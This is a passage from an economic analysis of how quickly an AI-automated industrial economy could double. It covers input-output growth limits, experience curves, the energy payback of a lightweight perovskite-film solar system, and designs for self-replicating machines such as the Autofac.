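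Lastly, firms could use more labour and less machinery. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms make this swap. An elasticity of 0.5 means that if labour becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to machinery, firms use about 5 per cent more labour per machine. In Binder's model, robots and computing do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the worker's wage. In response, half of all industries cut their other equipment per unit of output by more than half, and half of all industries more than double their robots and computing.

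This step extrapolates far beyond the evidence, because economists estimated those elasticities from small changes in wages and Binder applies them to a fall of more than 90 per cent. Extra robots with hand tools could replace some of the automatic handling equipment in a warehouse, but no number of them could replace a blast furnace. Binder treats the result as a sign that cheap labour could matter a lot, but puts little trust in the exact figure.

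All four changes together would give a growth rate of 1.28 per year, or 1.41 if equipment reaches Claude's limits. The economy would then double in about six months. The combined gain is smaller than it would otherwise be because construction delays reduce growth more when the economy is growing faster.

### Borrowing from older factories

American industry has used production methods that would allow faster growth than today's. Binder's analysis of input-output tables shows that the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, with or without provision for workers. For seventy years, manufacturers have made progress mainly by replacing workers with more and better machines. This raised output per worker, but it also increased the equipment needed per unit of output, and equipment limits how fast an automated economy can grow.

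An automated economy could not just copy the economy of 1947, which had no robots or chip plants. Binder therefore imagines each year's economy as a separate island with its own methods. Only the 2017 island can build robots and computers, and it ships them to the others. The islands trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium, but each must supply its own construction and business services. A computer program finds the cheapest source for each traded good among five years (1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017). Choosing a year means accepting everything its producers used, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also requires the construction and legal services of 1972.

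Of the 398 products in the 2017 tables, 97 are similar enough to their older versions to compare. Binder is most confident about the group measured in tonnes or units of energy. A second group is also measured in physical units, but its products have changed somewhat. The third group, mostly machinery, is compared by inflation-adjusted sales. The program usually takes heavy industrial goods from the oldest tables and machinery from the 1987 tables.

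| Methods | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Average methods of 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same, without provision for workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| All four changes to 2017 methods | 1.28–1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Older methods for the most comparable goods only, without provision for workers | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
| Older methods for all 97 goods, plus better management and short-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

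The last row leaves out the shift towards labour because the older methods already include it. Those methods show what firms did when labour was cheaper, which is better evidence than an elasticity extrapolated far beyond its range.

Binder's analysis still has weak points, especially for 1947. Binder had no breakdown of capital by type for that year and used the one for 1963. The Depression and the war had also held back private investment, so many factories were running old equipment that the accounts valued at very little. This may make the methods of 1947 appear to need less capital than they did. Binder also assumes that plants in every year had as much idle time as plants in 2017. If factories in the post-war boom already ran longer hours, the model double-counts some of the gain from longer hours.

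Wood is a large source of uncertainty. The model assumes that sawmills can draw on standing forests and finish timber 90 days after felling. If Binder instead allows a year for growing the wood, the growth rates in the historical exercise fall by 0.15 to 0.45 per year. Trees take decades to grow, so an economy using the older methods would have to rely on existing forests or find substitutes.

The comparison may also be too cautious. Firms could combine a 1947 furnace with 2017 office software, which the model excludes. Poorer countries today may use methods that need even less equipment, but Binder couldn't find detailed enough tables for them. Binder also couldn't find reliable data for China, but expects its maximum growth rate to be somewhat higher than America's because its industry uses more labour.

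Binder concludes that the maximum growth rate lies between 1 and 2 per year, so output could double in four to eight months. The slower end is much better supported. Removing offices and using older methods for the most comparable goods already gives seven and a half months, while reaching four or five requires nearly every uncertain step to work. Binder thinks known methods couldn't push growth much higher.

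The range also assumes that people reinvest all output and keep burning fossil fuels. In an August 2026 essay, Binder calculates that an economy using 2017 methods would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

### What experience curves predict

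Binder's estimates hold technology fixed, which would soon become unrealistic. Binder expects that within a few doublings, AI minds will far outnumber human ones and their inventions will transform production. Nobody can list those inventions in advance, so forecasters use experience curves, which relate a product's cost to the total quantity ever made.

In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that each doubling of the number of aircraft ever built cut the labour needed for the next one by 20 per cent, as *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) recounts. At that pace, three doublings roughly halve the labour needed per aircraft. Rocket launch costs have followed almost the same curve. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost per kilogram falls by 0.34 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the total payload capacity ever launched, so it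 halves about every three doublings.

Forethought found no trustworthy data on robots, so it collected similar figures for other industries. Most come from *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), which has data on 62 technologies.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve costs |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
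| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

The robot figure comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that doesn't provide its raw data. The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy measure research spending instead of units produced. Forethought accepts them, assuming that research would double whenever the number of robots did. It calls chips an outlier and concludes that the number of robots would double one to five times before their cost halved, which would double their growth rate.

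Suppose the economy starts out doubling once a year and costs halve every *n* doublings. After N doublings, growth is 2^(N/*n*) times as fast as at the start, and the time taken so far, in years, is

T = 1.44 × *n* × (1 − 2^(−N/*n*)).

Cutting the doubling time from one year to two weeks means growing 26 times as fast, which requires 4.7 halvings of cost. If each halving takes three doublings, the economy gets there after about 14 doublings. If costs fall a little with every new machine, the formula gives a total of just over four years. If costs instead stay level for three doublings and then halve at once, perhaps because firms replace a whole generation of plant together, the total is nearly six years. In that case, the first three doublings take three years and the next three take 18 months.

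| Doublings needed to halve costs | Doublings before industry doubles every two weeks | Years taken if costs fall smoothly | Years taken if costs fall in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 14 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 24 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 47 | 14 | 19 |

If the doubling time halved each time industry doubled, as the figure for robots implies, industry would be doubling every two weeks within two years. If each halving took ten doublings, the slow end of the range for chemicals and energy, reaching that speed would take 14 to 19 years and 47 doublings. Even 14 doublings would make industry 16,000 times larger, which may be more than the Earth can support.

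The formula has to fail at some point. If the doubling time halves every three doublings, it falls to two weeks after 4.2 years, and growth becomes infinitely fast two months later. The formula also assumes that building times shrink as quickly as costs, but experience curves describe only costs.

### Would the old curves still apply?

Past falls in cost may be a poor guide to growth in an automated economy because much of the saving was in labour. Wright's original curve measured only savings in labour. Binder's historical tables show that the maximum growth rate of American industry fell by more than half over seventy years, even though industry was gaining experience and cutting costs. Engineers were saving what was expensive, and in an automated economy they would presumably try to save machinery instead. But a curve that mixes savings in labour with savings in machinery can't show how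 quickly they would succeed.

Old industries would also learn more slowly than robot makers. If an industry has already made forty years' worth of goods at its current rate, yearly output has to double almost five times before the total ever made doubles once. Firms have made so few humanoid robots that they could double the total several times in a year or two, but steelmakers and cement makers could not do the same unless automated plants were different enough from existing ones to start new learning curves. Forethought acknowledges the risk that factories, machines or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and hold back everything else.

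The recent record of American manufacturing is a reason not to assume steady productivity gains. Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, report that growth in output per worker fell from roughly 3.5 per cent a year in 1987–2007 to near zero in 2010–2022, at leading firms as well as the rest. An experience curve could explain part of this. An industry that has produced at a constant rate for forty years adds only 30 per cent to its cumulative output in the next twelve. If costs halve with every three doublings of cumulative output, they should fall by 8 per cent in that time.

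A harder problem is that learning may depend on the passage of time as well as on output. Moore's law, in its general form, is that costs fall by a steady percentage each year, regardless of how much firms produce. Nagy and colleagues tested six such rules by using each to forecast costs that were already known, and Wright's law did best. But in all the data studied so far, production rose and costs fell roughly exponentially, according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026). Under those conditions, Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecasts.

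Costs may fall because of cumulative production or because of the passage of time, and these two explanations would give completely different forecasts in an industrial explosion. Suppose the total output of a product has doubled every three years while its cost has halved every nine. Either the three doublings or the nine years could have caused each halving. If the doublings are the cause, an economy that starts out doubling yearly would be doubling every two weeks after four to six years. If the passage of time is the cause, reaching that rate would take 42 years. If each accounts for half of the fall in costs, it would take about seven years and 26 doublings, even with smooth improvement.

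The Second World War helps separate the two explanations, because governments suddenly ordered far more of many products. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* describes a study of that period. The study indicates that the extra demand lowered prices, but it also found that a steady trend over time predicted costs about as well as Wright's law. So faster production would probably speed up learning, but by less than the simple calculation assumes.

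Some theory supports measuring learning by output instead of years. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) proposes that a learner improves by meeting and mastering new situations, and that costs keep falling slowly for a long time if many of those situations are rare. On this view, a thousand factories could learn about as much in a day as one factory does in a thousand days, if they share what they find. Copies of the same AI system could share it almost at once, which human firms have never been able to do.

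This works for faults that depend on how many machines are running, but metal fatigue and corrosion depend on how long each machine has run. If a bearing in a new design fails after six months, an economy that doubles yearly will have grown by about 40 per cent before anyone sees the problem. An economy that doubles every two weeks will have grown 8,000-fold, and most of its machines could contain the same bearing. Engineers can speed up some tests with extra heat or load, and equipment meant to last a year needs less testing than equipment meant to last thirty, but a year of testing would still span 26 two-week doublings.

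## How fast could a power system reproduce itself?

The energy needed to build a power system limits how fast it can reproduce itself. A system that takes a year to produce as much energy as went into building it can't double every month, and today's solar farms take about a year. Binder has designed a much lighter system, made mostly of plastic film, iron ore and aluminium wire, that might double in two or three weeks. That estimate covers only the power supply, and the rest of the economy could easily take longer to double.

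### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce the energy that building it took. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day. (One megajoule runs a one-kilowatt heater for about 17 minutes.) Its payback time is ten days. If all the electricity goes into making more panels, 100 panels deliver 1,000 MJ on the first day, which is enough to make ten more. The stock grows at a rate of 0.1 per day, which is 1 divided by the payback time. No economy that depends on these panels can grow faster, so

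*g* ≤ 1 / (energy payback time).

The shortest possible doubling time is 0.693 times the payback time, or about seven days here.

This is an upper limit because it counts only the energy needed to build the power system and leaves out every other input. Actual growth can be much lower. In the two-good economy from earlier, power plants alone would allow growth of up to 2 per year, since each $1 of their yearly output requires $0.50 of power plants. But that economy also needs machines, so it grows at only 0.84 per year.

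The gap is wider in real data. Binder calculates a payback time for each American industry from how much of its own output it needs, directly and through its suppliers, to expand. With plants on emergency hours and no provision for workers, oil and gas extraction would allow growth of 9 per year and electricity generation 12 per year. The maximum for the whole economy is 1.15 per year, before accounting for construction delays.

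### The slowdown from electrification

Those figures assume that industry keeps burning fossil fuels. When Binder replaces the fuels with electricity from large solar farms, the payback time of power generation rises from one month to 1.6 years. That alone limits growth to 0.64 per year. The maximum for the whole economy falls from 1.15 to 0.48 per year, so it would double every 17 months instead of every seven. The limit from power alone is a fairly good estimate of the economy's maximum here because power has become by far the slowest thing to copy, while machine-tool manufacturing has a payback time of only about a month.

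Solar power slows growth because nearly all its costs come at the start. A gas plant's operators buy fuel as they need it, while a solar farm's builders pay for decades of electricity before the farm produces any. This makes solar electricity very expensive in an economy that could have doubled in the meantime.

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares more power sources in an earlier calculation. It assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, since electric motors waste less energy than engines, and that demand for electricity rises 1.42-fold. Each row shows a grid with a single source, at the costs forecast for 2030. The economy is assumed to run on emergency hours and still provide for workers.

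| Power source | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time before construction delays |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Wind | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Fossil fuels, if oil and gas wells need five times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

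The solar-and-battery figure is 0.37 at 2023 costs and 0.49 at expected 2035 costs. Binder accepts that four hours of batteries would not be enough for a reliable supply, so even the last row is optimistic.

The slowdown is 43 per cent in the earlier calculation, with batteries, and 58 per cent in the later one. The later calculation cuts everything that serves workers, which should have raised growth, yet its solar figure of 0.48 is below the earlier one for solar without storage, even at 2023 costs (0.61). The difference probably comes from how each model prices solar equipment. By either calculation, an economy that gave up fossil fuels using today's equipment would take about a year and a half to double.

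Fossil fuels could power perhaps the first three doublings of the economy while industry learned to build something better than today's solar farms. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable, enough for one doubling but not two. Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times the size of today's. Coal could support a larger one still, although burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

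### Is a one-year payback a law of nature?

A commenter under Forethought's research note argued that solar power rules out fast doubling. The commenter cited a review of published studies in which panels took one to four years, depending on the technology, to generate as much energy as it took to make them, and called this "a hard limit" on any solar-powered factory that copies itself. Wind turbines took about half a year in one Brazilian study. Storage would add to these times, since aluminium smelters and chip plants can't shut down for long in cloudy weather. The commenter expected each copy to take years once the factory itself was included.

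The objection treats the payback time as the doubling time. With compounding, payback times of one to four years give a minimum doubling time of eight months to almost three years. The objection is otherwise sound for current panels. Binder finds payback times of around one year for today's methods of producing energy, including silicon panels in large solar farms.

Published payback times vary partly because researchers measure the output in two ways. Some count the electricity a panel delivers. Others count the fuel a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity, which contains much more energy and so makes the payback look shorter. The first method suits this question better because an economy that runs on solar power has to make new panels with the electricity its existing panels deliver.

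Better versions of today's panels would not shorten the energy payback time much. PV Tech's *Lifecycle study of perovskites finds lower environmental impact than silicon modules* describes an assessment of panels that add a layer of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light strongly, to ordinary silicon, using data from Oxford PV's factory in Germany. Over a 25-year life, the new panels had 6 to 18 per cent less environmental impact than silicon ones, allowing for the extra electricity they generate. If the payback time fell by a similar proportion, one year would become ten or eleven months, though environmental impact is not the same as energy use.

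Another commenter replied that no physical law requires a solar panel to take a year, rather than a day or two, to generate the energy used to make it, since duckweed, a small floating plant, can double that quickly on sunlight. The first commenter mostly agreed. Efficiency can't rise much further, so the gains would have to come from using less energy to make each panel, and the commenter expected those gains to stop once panels became too fragile to survive a windstorm.

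### The minimum energy in a kilogram of metal

Making a panel's materials more efficiently would reduce the energy needed to build it, but thermodynamics limits the savings. For example, iron ore is mostly iron combined with oxygen, and separating the two takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the method. Chemists calculate this minimum, the Gibbs free energy of synthesis, from standard tables. It ranges from a few megajoules per kilogram to a few tens, depending on the material.

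Industry already makes the most important metals with close to the minimum possible energy. Steel takes about 13 MJ per kilogram, and the minimum is 6.6. For aluminium, the minimum is 29 MJ per kilogram. Smelting alone uses about 54, and Binder allows 76 for the finished metal. The world's best plants are within a factor of about two of the minimum for both metals, and decades of engineering have barely changed that. Getting closer usually takes more equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat, and a fast-growing economy is short of equipment.

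Some materials have more room for improvement in theory. The minimum energy needed to make copper is below zero, because most copper ore contains sulphur, and turning that sulphur into sulphuric acid releases more energy than freeing the metal requires. In practice, copper takes about 37 MJ per kilogram, because miners must dig and crush some 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Titanium production also uses far more energy than the minimum, and every attempt to replace the standard process has failed.

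Better chemistry could cut the energy needed to make most bulk materials by perhaps a factor of two to four. Cutting the time a power system takes to reproduce itself from a year to a few days would require a much larger energy saving, which could come only from making the equipment lighter.

### A power system that lasts a year

Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder's system needs to last only one year, because durability is worth little when growth is this fast.

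The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Machines unroll it over the ground and fix it with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, including the staples. Two perovskite layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, capture different parts of the spectrum. About half of the energy needed to make the panel goes into the plastic sheets, and the next largest share goes into aluminium oxide coatings that keep out water.

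At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. Binder assumes that the panel converts 25 per cent of it and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. Making a square metre of panel takes 4.1 MJ, which it produces in 28 hours.

Recovering the energy used to build the rest of the system takes longer. Iron-air batteries supply power at night. They charge by turning iron ore into metallic iron and discharge by letting it rust. They return only about 55 per cent of the energy put into them, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for lithium-ion batteries, so the system needs about a third more panels. But lithium-ion batteries require roughly ten times as much material for the same storage, and obtaining iron ore takes almost no energy.

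Copper cables collect the current from each hectare of panels, and a converter raises the voltage for transmission. Bare aluminium lines on steel towers then carry the power to industry. When the lines are 1,000 kilometres long, the whole system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it: 1.8 for the panels, 2.0 for the batteries and 6.6 for the cables, converters and lines. Most of that energy goes into making the equipment that moves electricity. The total would be 4.3 days if the factories stood beside the panels and 28 days if they were 3,000 kilometres away.

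Batteries save energy overall on long routes. Without them, the lines have to carry the midday peak and then sit idle all night, so they need about 2.5 times as much conductor for the same average power. At 1,000 kilometres, the system has a payback time of 10.4 days with storage and 12.3 days without it. If industry could make every material using the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the payback time with storage would fall to 3.4 days.

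### Adding the factories

With an energy payback time of 10.4 days, the system could double in about a week, not counting the energy needed to build its factories, such as smelters and battery plants. Including that energy makes doubling slower, because a fast-growing economy has little time to recover it.

Binder's aluminium smelting pot, for example, uses 27 tonnes of steel, 45 tonnes of carbon blocks and 86 tonnes of concrete, along with other materials, and takes 2.6 million MJ to build. In a year, it produces 810 tonnes of aluminium, which takes 62 million MJ to make. The pot therefore uses as much energy in about 16 days of smelting as it took to build, a period Binder calls its break-even time. Over a year of production, building the pot adds only 4 per cent to the energy needed to make the metal. But when capital grows at a rate *g*, the average machine is only 1/*g* old. If *g* is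 0.05 per day, the average pot is 20 days old, and its construction adds 80 per cent.

Each process therefore adds its direct payback time multiplied by (1 + *g* × break-even time). The table shows the four processes, out of 36, whose factories matter most. The last column is the product of the two before it, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Process | Direct payback (days) | Break-even time (days) | Factory term (days²) |
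|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting | 2.97 | 16 | 46 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 | 29 |
| Making silicon power devices | 0.12 | 151 | 17 |
| Copper smelting and refining | 0.38 | 21 | 8 |
| The other 32 processes | 6.6 | varies | 54 |
| Total | 10.4 | | 154 |

The total payback time is now 10.4 + 154*g* days. Growth can't exceed 1 divided by that, so the fastest possible rate satisfies

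154*g*² + 10.4*g* = 1.

The solution is *g* = 0.054 per day, or about 20 per year, so the system doubles every 13 days. At that growth rate, the factories raise the payback time from 10.4 days to nearly 19.

### Adding the delays

As with any plant, the longer energy is tied up before production starts, the more it slows growth. Most of Binder's processing steps take hours. The slowest, refining copper and nickel, takes a week, but those metals carry only about 4 per cent of the system's energy. A solar field finished at sunset also produces nothing until morning. On average, energy goes in 2.4 days before the system starts producing. The factories take longer, usually two to three weeks and up to five for the hottest. These delays lengthen the doubling time from 13 days to 16.

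| Design | Direct payback (days) | Doubling time with factories (days) | With factories and delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry beside the panels, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Industry beside the panels, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| Industry 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| Industry 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

In the first design, the power equipment takes less than two days to generate the energy used to make it, but the system takes over nine days to double. Making the panels even thinner would hardly help, because most of that time goes into building factories, which also stand idle at night.

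All these figures assume that each factory is next door to its suppliers. Binder then adds a delay to every link in the supply chain for loading, waiting and transport. Materials pass through two or three links, so a 12-day delay on each could add about a month in total. Even so, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month for all four designs.

The same method can show what happens with longer waits. If all the energy had to go in 30 days before the system started, the equation would become

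(154*g*² + 10.4*g*) × exp(30*g*) = 1,

and the 1,000-kilometre system with storage would double every 24 days. A wait of six months would make that about two months. Real power projects take much longer. Binder allows a day and a half to put up and test an overhead line, whereas new high-voltage lines routinely take seven to ten years or more in the United States, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, and large transformers take two to four years to arrive. Much of that time goes on permits, lawsuits and queues.

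### How reliable is the design?

Nobody has built this system, and Binder allows for decades of engineering progress before anyone could. The system is therefore a poor guide to how fast an automated economy could grow at first, unless AI did those decades of work very quickly.

The factory estimates look like the weakest part because they came from an AI model, Claude. Binder asked it to design the lightest plant that could carry out each process for a year, and to estimate how long the plant would take to build. Binder compared the ten most important results with today's American industries. Most of the plants contain between one and six times less energy, relative to what passes through them, than their American equivalents, though two contain more. The delivery fleet contains 19 times less, partly because Binder's vehicles run day and night.

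The doubling time isn't very sensitive to these numbers. If every factory took ten times as much energy to build, 154 would become 1,540, and the system would double every 31 days instead of every 13. Binder's own check, which uses the equipment recorded in the 2017 input-output tables in place of Claude's designs, gives a similar doubling time of 32 days, before delays. If the panels, batteries and lines also took ten times as much energy to make as Binder estimates, the doubling time would still be under three months.

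The battery depends on a catalyst made of iron, nitrogen and carbon that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, far short of a year. The short testing matters less in a system that doubles every 16 days, because the average battery is then only about 550 hours old. Simpler catalysts could also replace this one, which would lower the energy returned only from 55 per cent to about 50.

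The amount of storage is a bigger concern. Binder's figures imply batteries that hold about 12 hours of average output, enough for a night but not for a week of cloud. Each extra day of storage would add about 3.8 days to the payback time. Three extra days would therefore double the payback time to roughly 22 days, and the system would take at least 19 days to double in size, before any delays. Long transmission lines reduce the need for storage, since the weather is rarely bad everywhere at once, but they already account for the largest share of the payback time.

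Film panels with two perovskite layers are not yet made at scale. The best laboratory cells convert 28 per cent of sunlight, and Binder expects finished panels to reach 22 to 25 per cent. The calculation uses 25 per cent. Solar manufacturing still centres on silicon. Total solar capacity passed 2 terawatts in 2024, according to Willis et al. (2026), who forecast the environmental impact of making far more panels and compare only silicon technologies, three in all.

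The panels don't need to last long while the system keeps growing. If they failed after three months, a system that doubled every 16 days would have to make only about 2 per cent more of them. But a storm could destroy new and old panels together over a wide area. If panels had to be ten times as heavy to survive the wind, the direct payback time would rise from 10.4 days to about 26, and the system would take at least three weeks to double.

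Nuclear and fossil power would avoid the problems of night and weather. Binder estimates that, at the physical limit, both could also generate as much energy as it took to build them within days or weeks. But reactors are large, and even one of the fastest-built took four years. Fusion, which two commenters under Forethought's note expected superhuman AI to master, would probably need large plants too. Each hectare of a solar field, by contrast, can start generating power as soon as crews finish it.

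### What else has to double?

A power system that doubled every 16 days would still need customers and suppliers that grew as fast. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have much longer supply chains. The design accounts for the energy that goes into its own field robots and power electronics, but not for the wider industry that makes robots and the computers that control them. Energy may be a minor part of what makes that industry hard to expand quickly.

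Chips are the clearest reason for doubt. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States considers AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. Even if capable humanoid robots also arrived tomorrow, the engineer expects chip output to grow by 8.4 to 9.1 per cent a year, up from 7 per cent. This forecast covers the next two to three years, and an average chip plant takes almost two years to build, so it mainly describes what existing plants could do. It suggests that growth would start slowly, but it doesn't establish how fast the industry could eventually grow.

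In Binder's input-output model, if energy cost nothing and everything else stayed as it was in 2017, the maximum growth rate would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, enough to double the economy every five and a half months. Machine tools and steelworks would then limit growth. For the economy to double in weeks, engineers would have to redesign them as drastically as Binder has redesigned the solar panel.

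## What do self-replicating machines and living things show?

Engineers have been designing machines that copy themselves since the 1940s, and their designs give some idea of how fast industry could double if people rebuilt it for that purpose. Machines of ordinary size would take months or years to copy themselves. The fastest design with a detailed published sketch, a miniature machine shop, would take about five weeks, but it would need electronics from an outside supplier. Some insects and plants double in about a day. Matching them would probably require a form of nanotechnology that doesn't yet exist.

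### Designs for machines that copy themselves

John von Neumann, whose theory of growing economies appeared earlier, also worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, explains why this is puzzling. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it stamps out, so it seems that a machine can only make things simpler than itself.

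Von Neumann's solution was to give the machine a written description of itself. The machine follows the description to build a second machine, then puts a copy of the description inside it so that the second machine can do the same. Living cells use DNA in much the same way.

This shows that a machine can copy itself in principle, but not that it can manufacture its own parts, because von Neumann's machine built copies of itself from finished ones. Freitas and Merkle report one critic's complaint that it would need at least 32,000 parts, including vacuum tubes, motors and batteries. Later designers wanted machines that could start from raw materials, and Freitas and Merkle give the mass and copying time of three such designs.

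| Design | Mass | Time to build a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Lackner and Wendt's "auxons", for a desert (1995) | about 20 kg | 4.6 months |
| NASA's lunar factory (1980) | 100 tonnes | 1 year |
| Freitas's space probe | 443 tonnes | 54 years |

A commenter under Forethought's research note suggested a quick way to see why the times are so long:

replication time = (energy needed to make a kilogram of machine) / (power used by each kilogram of machine).

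By the commenter's estimate, industrial equipment takes about 100 MJ per kilogram to make, and each kilogram runs on 1 to 10 watts. At 10 watts, a kilogram of machinery takes 116 days to use as much energy as it takes to make another kilogram. At 1 watt, it takes just over three years. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, and the formula assumes that no machine ever stands idle. But they are calculated from physical quantities instead of prices, and the one-year doubling time that Binder got from input-output tables falls between them.

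The commenter cited NASA's study and two recent designs for self-copying factories on asteroids as sources for such figures. The commenter also acknowledged that NASA's study and the earlier asteroid design, from 2021, contain little about how to make electronics.

### The last few per cent

A self-replicating system's closure is the share of its parts and materials that it can make itself. Designers often measure closure by weight, which overstates how self-sufficient the system is because the hardest parts to make are usually light. For example, a factory that makes 98 per cent of its parts and materials by weight may still have to buy all its computer chips.

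A small gap matters because the outside supply has to double as fast as the system does. Suppose a thousand machines double every month, and each new machine needs a kit of electronics from a supplier that makes 10,000 kits a month. The machines double four times, to 16,000. The next doubling would need 16,000 kits, so from then on their number rises by only 10,000 a month. After a year there are 96,000 machines, whereas uninterrupted doubling would have produced about four million.

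If the system made the kits too, it would have to include the plants that produce them, and chip plants, with their specialised suppliers, can't be small. A factory that could fit in a shed without chip-making might need a city's worth of equipment to make chips as well, so making the last 2 per cent of the system by weight could require far more plant than making the first 98. Chips are also hard to do without. Designers can often replace copper with aluminium, or a good bearing with a worse one, but a machine with no human operator needs a computer somewhere.

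An entire economy doesn't have this problem, because it already makes its own chips. In the fastest-growing economy described in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, electronics accounts for 6.4 per cent of output, up from 1.1 per cent today, a large but manageable increase. Closure is mainly a problem for compact factories, which are the designs expected to double much faster than the economy as a whole.

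### What engineers have built

Nobody has built a machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials, though several projects have done part of the job. Researchers have demonstrated a Lego robot that can replicate, but *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots* dismisses earlier work of this kind as "trivial self-replication from pre-fabricated components". RepRap, a project to build a machine that could replicate itself, announced success and showed a parent machine beside its child. Nielsen's *Machine replicates itself* reports the announcement but adds that RepRap makes only the parts unique to it. People have to add the standard parts by hand.

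The closest thing in industry to a self-replicating machine was a factory in which robots made robots. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, opened the $38 million plant in January 1981, and it ran without anyone present for one or two shifts out of three, according to Freitas and Merkle. Fanuc expected the plant to make $70 million of robots and other equipment in its first year with 100 staff. It expected output to reach $300 million a year within five years with 200 staff, with the plant using some of its own robots to expand.

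Fanuc's plan implied that output would double only every two and a half years, even though the plant's annual sales were nearly twice its cost. At that rate, sales would equal the cost of a second plant in about six months. But sales are a poor measure of self-replication, because they include the value of bought-in parts and materials, and because Fanuc wanted to sell robots, not keep them all.

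Freitas and Merkle think nobody has gone further for financial reasons. A seed factory that takes between a month and a year to copy itself would need 20 doublings, or roughly 2 to 20 years, to grow a millionfold. Until then, the owner has to pay skilled people to operate it by remote control and has nothing to sell, and the design may be obsolete by the end. AI operators would remove most of the wage bill, but the owner would still have to wait. The lack of self-replicating factories so far is therefore only weak evidence that they are impossible.

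### Why small machines copy themselves faster

If an engineer shrinks a milling machine and its workpiece to a fifth of their size in every dimension, but the cutter still moves through metal at the same speed, the machine finishes in a fifth of the time because each pass is a fifth as long. Its cuts are also a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, so it removes 1/25 as much metal per second. But the machine weighs 1/125 as much, so it can process its own weight in metal in a fifth of the time.

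In general, replication time is proportional to length, or to the cube root of mass. Freitas and Merkle find the same rule for a factory made of nested cubes, in which small cubes make parts for larger ones. Adding a stage twice as wide multiplies the factory's mass by eight but its output by only four, so the factory takes twice as long to produce its own weight.

Living things follow a slightly different rule. Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, most of them only proposals. The trend is

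t = 1.78 × 10^7 × M^(1/4),

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. Cutting the mass 10,000-fold makes replication ten times as fast. Under the cube-root rule, it would be more than 20 times as fast.

| Mass | Replication time on the trendline |
|---|---|
| 10^-15 kg (a bacterium) | 53 minutes |
| 1 milligram (roughly a fruit fly) | 6.5 days |
| 1 kilogram | 7 months |
| 100 tonnes | 10 years |

On this line, a machine that copied itself in two weeks would weigh about 20 milligrams, but the fit is too loose for that to be a real limit. Freitas and Merkle say that the lunar factory, the auxons and the space probe all lie close to the line, but the chart covers nearly 20 orders of magnitude, so even points close to the line can have large errors. The formula gives ten years for the lunar factory, whose designers expected one year. It gives 14 months for the auxons instead of 4.6, and 15 years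 for the probe instead of 54.

The chart also mixes very different tasks. The Lego robot replicates unusually fast for its size because it is simple. Freitas and Merkle list other factors that affect replication time, including the number of parts, how raw the materials are, and how much of the control and processing happens outside the machine. Size clearly matters, but a designer can gain just as much speed by starting with more processed materials, as the fastest proposal does.

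### A machine shop in a one-metre box

Freitas and Merkle recount that the physicist Richard Feynman proposed a remote-controlled machine shop that would build a copy of itself four times smaller, which would build another four times smaller again, and so on down to the scale of molecules. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Carl Feynman, 2024) proposes shrinking a machine shop only once, by a factor of five, and then having the smaller shop make copies of its own size.

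The result, which he calls an Autofac, is a metal shed one metre across that weighs 50 kilograms. It contains a robot 30 centimetres tall, a lathe, a milling machine, a small oven, and tools for winding motors, drawing wire and grinding ball bearings. AI in a distant data centre controls it all. Given a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other supplies, the Autofac builds a copy of itself in about a month.

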